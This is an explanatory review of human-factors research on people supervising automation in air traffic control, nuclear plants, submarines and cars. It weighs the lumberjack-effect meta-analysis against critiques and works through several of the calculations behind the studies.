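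Carvell and colleagues are testing software that could do the controller's job. They built a computer version of the basic course that NATS gives its trainees and put two programs through it. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, while Falcon searches for the best set of flight paths by trying many variations. An instructor watches each program direct traffic in three half-hour exercises and grades it as if it were a student, on safety, controlling, planning and coordination. The programs do not have to talk to pilots, and the grading leaves out human factors.

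This tests how well software controls traffic, but it could easily also test how well a person supervises the software. To check that instructors grade consistently, Carvell and colleagues had at least seven of them judge each of 19 recorded runs, some controlled by the programs and some by human trainees. If the instructors also pressed a button whenever they saw a conflict developing, and some recordings included a conflict that the program had failed to resolve, the researchers could compare the advance notification times of people watching a machine with those of controllers directing the same traffic.

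De Rooij describes Maastricht's plan to introduce its automation in three stages, which would give controllers quite different jobs. In the first, software would handle simple flights only with the controller's approval. In the second, it would not need approval, but the controller would remain responsible for the flights and could take them back. In the third, it would run a whole sector of simple traffic, and the controller would neither monitor nor be responsible for that sector, although the software could still request supervision.

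The middle stage most resembles passive monitoring, because the controller is responsible for flights that someone else is directing. Starting with simple flights and quiet nights would keep traffic within the range where the monitors in the 2001 experiment did as well as active controllers. It would also mean long uneventful periods, and none of the NASA runs described here lasted longer than an hour. The last stage is closer to the blank display in Mercer's experiment. The controller would not be expected to notice conflicts but, if called to help, would face a sector full of aircraft they had not been watching.

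## Tests in other supervisory jobs, 2014 to 2026

None of the experiments with working controllers compared how people who direct aircraft and people who supervise software that directs them handle a conflict the software failed to resolve. Researchers in other fields have come closer to that comparison, using simulated power plants, submarines and cars. Some think the results follow a general rule that the more of a job a machine does, the worse people do when it fails. If they are right, the late reports in Metzger and Parasuraman's 2001 experiment may be one case of a wider problem.

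### The lumberjack effect

Giving a machine more of a task improves performance and reduces the person's workload while the machine works, but when it fails, performance suffers more than if the machine had been doing less. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this rule the lumberjack effect in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, because tall trees fall harder than short ones. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which three of them published with Huiyang Li.

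The meta-analysts ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation, meaning how much of the task the machine does. Working without help ranked 0. The steps of a task, in order, were gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system ranked higher if it did more of one step or took on a later one. Software that warns a controller about Flights 12 and 80 would rank below software that also recommends a turn for Flight 80. Software that sends the instruction itself would rank higher still.

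They then ranked the systems in each experiment by their results, giving two systems different ranks only if the results differed significantly. Kendall's tau measures how well the two rankings agree. It is +1 if every increase in automation goes with a better result, −1 if every increase goes with a worse one, and 0 if there is no trend.

Suppose an experiment compares manual work, a simple aid and full automation, and only the people who had full automation do worse after a breakdown. Of the three possible pairs of conditions, two show a decline and one is a tie. The version of the formula that allows for ties gives:

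tau = −2 ÷ √(3 × 2) = −0.82

Tau measures how consistent an effect is, not how large, so it would be the same for a delay of two seconds or two minutes.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | p, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | .0005 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | .031 |
| Workload, by the person's own rating | 12 | −0.24 | .056 |
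| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | .049 |

The benefit while the automation works is the best supported of these results. The workload result is weaker than it looks, because the published t value of −1.28 for 12 experiments gives a one-tailed p of about .11, not .056. The awareness result is almost exactly at the usual significance threshold, even with a one-tailed test, which is easier to pass.

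The measure of performance after a breakdown also differs from that in the 2001 air traffic experiment. The meta-analysts included experiments in which the automation stopped completely and people had to do the whole task by hand again. The people monitoring in Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment only had to report conflicts. A complete breakdown is presumably easier to notice than one missed conflict, but it leaves the person with more to do.

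### A threshold at choosing actions

The meta-analysts concluded that the harm is most likely when automation moves from analyzing information to choosing actions. Their explanation draws on Slamecka and Graf's finding that people remember words better when they produce them. Someone who has to choose each action understands the situation better, and so is better prepared to take over.

This would fit the results of the flight-strip studies and of Endsley and Kiris's experiment. A conflict probe that only warns the controller would then be on the safe side of the threshold, but software that picks the turn would not.

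The figures behind the threshold look impressive. Six of the 18 experiments included systems on both sides of it, and for these the average tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, compared with −0.34 overall. However, only two of the six had measured performance after a breakdown. Their taus were −0.82 and −1, and the same three researchers (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch) ran both experiments. Without these two, the average for the remaining seven is:

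(−0.337 × 9 + 1.816) ÷ 7 = −0.17

That is not significantly different from zero. Leaving out two of the three most favorable results would weaken almost any meta-analysis, so this does not show there is no effect. But the claim that choosing actions is the dangerous step depends heavily on one group's work.

### The missing professionals

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, think the rule fails in realistic work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that 14 of the 18 experiments used students. Of the other four, one used airline pilots, one used air traffic controllers, and two used military personnel. One of the military tasks was outside the participants' expertise, and the other was futuristic and overlapped only partly with what they knew.

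The controllers in the meta-analysis came from Metzger and Parasuraman's 2005 experiments with a conflict detection aid. These experiments supply its only result on professionals' performance after a breakdown. The meta-analysts recorded that result as zero, along with the results on their other five measures. The zeros are hard to reconcile with the original findings, in which a reliable aid improved the controllers' performance and an inaccurate one made them worse at detecting one conflict. Combining several measures into one ranking may have hidden both effects. Jamieson and Skraaning then gave the zeros too much weight by using them as evidence that the rule does not apply to professionals.

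Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that anyone can rank real systems by degree of automation. They cite a Federal Aviation Administration report on airlines that had defined fixed levels of cockpit automation for their pilots. Several dropped the levels because pilots can combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions in many ways, with no obvious order from less to more automation. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone had found such levels useful, and no one said they had.

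*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes six nuclear plant scenarios that two process experts and a nuclear engineer had sorted into high and low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the sorting by counting how many automatic devices were active and for how long, but almost any classification was possible depending on the formula they used.

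This is a serious problem for designers who want to look up the right level of automation in a table. It matters less when comparing two versions of the same job, because we don't need a formula to tell that a controller who issues every clearance is doing more than one who watches software issue them.

### Three nuclear experiments

In the same 2018 slides, Jamieson and Skraaning go back over three experiments on what happens to operators under high automation.

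In a 2009 experiment, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. The operators had never worked with automation that ran the whole plant. The researchers used awareness scores, performance scores and button presses by an expert observer to find moments when operators had fallen out of the loop. They found 17 probable cases, but after experts examined these, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. The experiment varied staffing and displays but apparently not the amount of automation, so it could not show whether operators would have done better with less.

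The other two experiments tested computerized procedures, which guide operators through the steps of a task and can do some of the work. In the earlier one, at the French electricity company EDF, people worked more efficiently with automated procedures during normal operation, F(2, 10) = 6.80. The amount of automation did not affect awareness, workload or performance after a failure. The degrees of freedom suggest that only six people took part. One slide describes the participants as mostly engineers, but a later one lists them as licensed operators.

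*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) appears to be the full report of the later procedure experiment. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator, either by hand or with one of three degrees of automation. Their awareness rose with more automation, which is the opposite of the lumberjack prediction. Neither their workload nor their performance after a failure changed detectably.

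The evidence that awareness rose is not very strong. The slides report F(3, 63) = 2.68, and the usual threshold for statistical significance is about 2.75. A separate test for a steady rise across the four conditions found a large effect, so awareness may well have improved. The result gives no sign that it fell.

### Did the right thing fail?

Wickens and colleagues replied that the 2020 paper had not tested their rule, the lumberjack effect, which is about people whose automation has failed. Their most important objection was that the crews' automation, the procedure software, kept working when a relief valve in the simulated plant failed to close.

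The air traffic equivalent would be Flight 12 losing an engine while the conflict probe kept running normally. A better probe might well help the controller through the emergency, but that would not be evidence about conflicts the probe misses. This objection seems right, and it makes the finding that performance did not suffer much less informative.

They also object to the awareness test, which asked operators how important various plant readings were at a given moment. An operator might know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, just as a controller can know that altitudes matter without noticing that Flights 12 and 80 are at the same one. Jamieson and Skraaning had partly answered this criticism in 2018, saying that the test responded to changes of scenario and had worked well in another experiment. That shows the test measures something, but not necessarily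 what an operator needs to know when automation fails.

The crews reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty with more automation, F(3, 63) = 5.12, which supported the lumberjack effect. Wickens and colleagues think the 2020 paper should have given these reports more weight. But self-ratings have been unreliable in this field. Willems and Truitt's monitors felt most aware in the run where they remembered least, so the crews' feeling of being out of the loop could also be wrong.

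Only eight crews took part, so a comparison of two conditions would reliably detect only differences larger than about one standard deviation. Jamieson and Skraaning note that experiments with similar methods in the same laboratory had found the effects they tested for, but those effects may have been larger. Wickens and colleagues also object that nobody measured routine performance, so the experiment could not show a trade-off between performance in normal operation and performance during a failure. This omission matters less for safety, because a crew that copes badly with a failure is a concern whether or not the automation helped beforehand.

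In another nuclear study, Tao (2021) found that highly automated emergency procedures improved operators' performance and reduced their workload but lowered their awareness. The pattern that Jamieson and Skraaning found therefore doesn't always appear in realistic work.

Their criticism of the sample is still valid, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings. The nuclear experiments don't refute the lumberjack effect, but hardly any studies have shown that it occurs among professionals. The air traffic experiments of 2001 and 2005 are unusual in having tested qualified controllers.

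### Contacts around a submarine

Submarine track management resembles conflict detection more closely than running a power plant does. The operator follows the ships around the submarine, called contacts, on a display. *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2022) compares automation that recommends actions with automation that carries them out. In the experiment, participants watched each contact's position and heading to classify it and mark its closest point of approach.

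Finding the closest point of approach takes the same geometry as finding a conflict. Suppose a submarine is heading north at 6 knots, and a contact 4 miles to the east and 3 miles to the north is heading west at 12 knots. Seen from the submarine, the contact moves 12 miles west and 6 miles south each hour. The time to the closest point is:

(4 × 12 + 3 × 6) ÷ (12² + 6²) = 0.37 hours, or 22 minutes

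By then the contact will have moved 4.4 miles west and 2.2 miles south relative to the submarine, and the two will be 0.9 miles apart. Controllers make the same kind of estimate for Flights 12 and 80, but those aircraft approach each other at 679 knots, compared with 13 knots for the submarine and the ship. During a two-minute delay, the aircraft close by about 23 miles and the vessels by less than half a mile, so the same lapse of attention could be dangerous in air traffic control but trivial on the submarine.

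The researchers took separate measures of whether participants detected an automation failure and how well they performed when they returned to manual work. Most of the experiments described so far measured only one of these. Measuring both matters because someone might be slow to notice that the software has missed a contact but handle it well once they know.

### Conflicts that the software left alone

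*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) returned to air traffic control. Co-author Shayne Loft had earlier modeled how controllers judge conflicts. The researchers trained 204 students to run a simulated sector that typically held eight aircraft. After half an hour of practice without automation, each student worked three half-hour sessions with one of two kinds of software.

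The lower-degree software colored every pair of aircraft converging at the same altitude. The student had to judge which pairs would lose separation and resolve those conflicts. The higher-degree software resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft up 1,000 feet. Of the 30 conflicts, both kinds of software missed the same six, which the student had to find and resolve unaided. All the students also accepted aircraft into the sector and handed them off.

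This comes close to comparing active control with supervision. Students with the lower-degree software made the decisions and resolved the conflicts, while those with the higher-degree software had little to do about conflicts unless the software missed one. The higher-degree group took 12.1 seconds longer on average to resolve the missed conflicts, but was not significantly less likely to resolve them (p = .14). The 2001 experiment also found later reports but no significant difference in misses.

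The delay is much shorter than the two minutes in that experiment. At 510 knots, an aircraft covers 1.7 miles in 12.1 seconds. The difference was modest compared with the variation between students (d = 0.46). If we picked one student at random from each group, the supervisor would be slower about 63 percent of the time.

Part of the delay may have come from the coloring. The lower-degree software colored the conflicts it caught and all 18 pairs that would come close but pass safely, so any uncolored pair converging at the same altitude was in conflict. A student who realized this could act at once, without estimating how close the aircraft would come. The higher-degree software left both the 6 missed conflicts and the 18 safe pairs unmarked, so students using it had to tell them apart. Probably few students worked out the shortcut, because each session had only two missed conflicts, but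 the experiment cannot separate its effect from the effect of supervising.

Griffiths and colleagues had no group that worked the main sessions without automation, so they can say that the supervisors were slower than people with a simpler aid, but not whether they were slower than people with no aid.

The delay also appeared in light traffic, with only eight aircraft and 28 pairs to check, whereas Metzger and Parasuraman found no disadvantage to monitoring with 11 aircraft. Students may find eight aircraft as demanding as professionals find many more. They may also have had a reason to stop checking that Metzger and Parasuraman's monitors did not, because the software had just resolved several conflicts correctly.

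Evidence about trust gives this second explanation mixed support. The supervisors trusted their software much more than the other students did (d = 0.95). But when a student's trust rose above its usual level, that student became more likely to resolve the next missed conflict. In an earlier experiment with the same higher-degree software, Griffiths and colleagues found that a rise in trust made students slower, by almost 10 seconds per point on a ten-point scale for those whose trust was already high. The new experiment did not replicate that result.

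Boredom does not explain the misses well either. If it were the main cause, students should have missed fewer conflicts when they were busier, but students in both groups missed more after their own workload had risen. Each extra point of workload reduced the odds of resolving a missed conflict by a factor of 1.75, which would take a student who normally resolves 80 percent of them down to about 70 percent.

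### Drivers who look away

Controllers in the simulators had little to do except watch traffic, but people who supervise machines at work often have other tasks. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a meta-analysis of driving studies, covers cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead but still requires the driver to watch the road, and automation that drives the car and makes it possible to stop watching. With either system, drivers who were also doing something unrelated to driving were less aware of the situation than in manual driving.

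Driver distraction is a different problem from the one in the 2001 experiment, where monitors had nothing else to attend to and still detected conflicts late. Designers could address distraction by checking where the driver is looking, but that would help little if people can look steadily at a display and still notice less, as Willems and Truitt's eye tracking suggests.

Researchers have not settled how large the problem is in partly automated cars. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the earlier findings as mixed. Some studies found that drivers glanced away from the road much more often when the automation was on, and researchers disagreed about whether it changed drivers' workload.

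### Which conditions carry over

These results are so uneven that a single rule about the amount of automation is a poor way to predict how people will perform in another job. It is safer to base the prediction on how closely that job matches the conditions under which controllers were slow.

| Condition | In the air traffic experiments | Where a similar delay is more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Density of events | Monitors were late with 17 aircraft but not with 11 | Jobs with many items that have to be compared with one another |
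| Time available | A conflict became a loss of separation within minutes | Jobs where a fault becomes serious within minutes |
| Loss of authority | Monitors in 2001 could only report conflicts | Jobs where the supervisor cannot approve or overrule actions |
| Practice | Years of directing traffic, but only hours of monitoring | New supervisory jobs for people who used to do the work |
| Feedback | Missed conflicts became visible on the display | Uncertain, but hidden errors give people less chance to improve |
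| How often the supervised party fails | Several scripted conflicts in a session | Uncertain, because real systems usually fail much less often |

The density of events depends on whether the supervised items interact. A controller with 17 aircraft has 136 pairs to consider, but a supervisor of 17 machines that never affect one another has only 17 things to check. If the people monitoring in 2001 were slow because they didn't know which pairs they could ignore, supervisors of independent machines should be slowed much less.

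Authority and practice are harder to assess because the 2001 experiment changed both at once. A nuclear operator who has always supervised automatic systems may have learned ways of keeping track that a controller on their first day of monitoring has not. This could be one reason professional crews in Jamieson and Skraaning's experiments showed so little harm, although the small samples and working software are enough to explain it.

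How often the supervised party fails may matter most for reliable automation, but experiments reproduce this condition worst. Griffiths's students met a missed conflict every 15 minutes on average. The earlier estimate for software that solves 98 percent of conflicts was one missed conflict per eight-hour shift, which is 32 times less often. The 102 supervisors in Griffiths's experiment faced 612 missed conflicts in total, and researchers would need 612 full shifts to collect as many at the slower rate.
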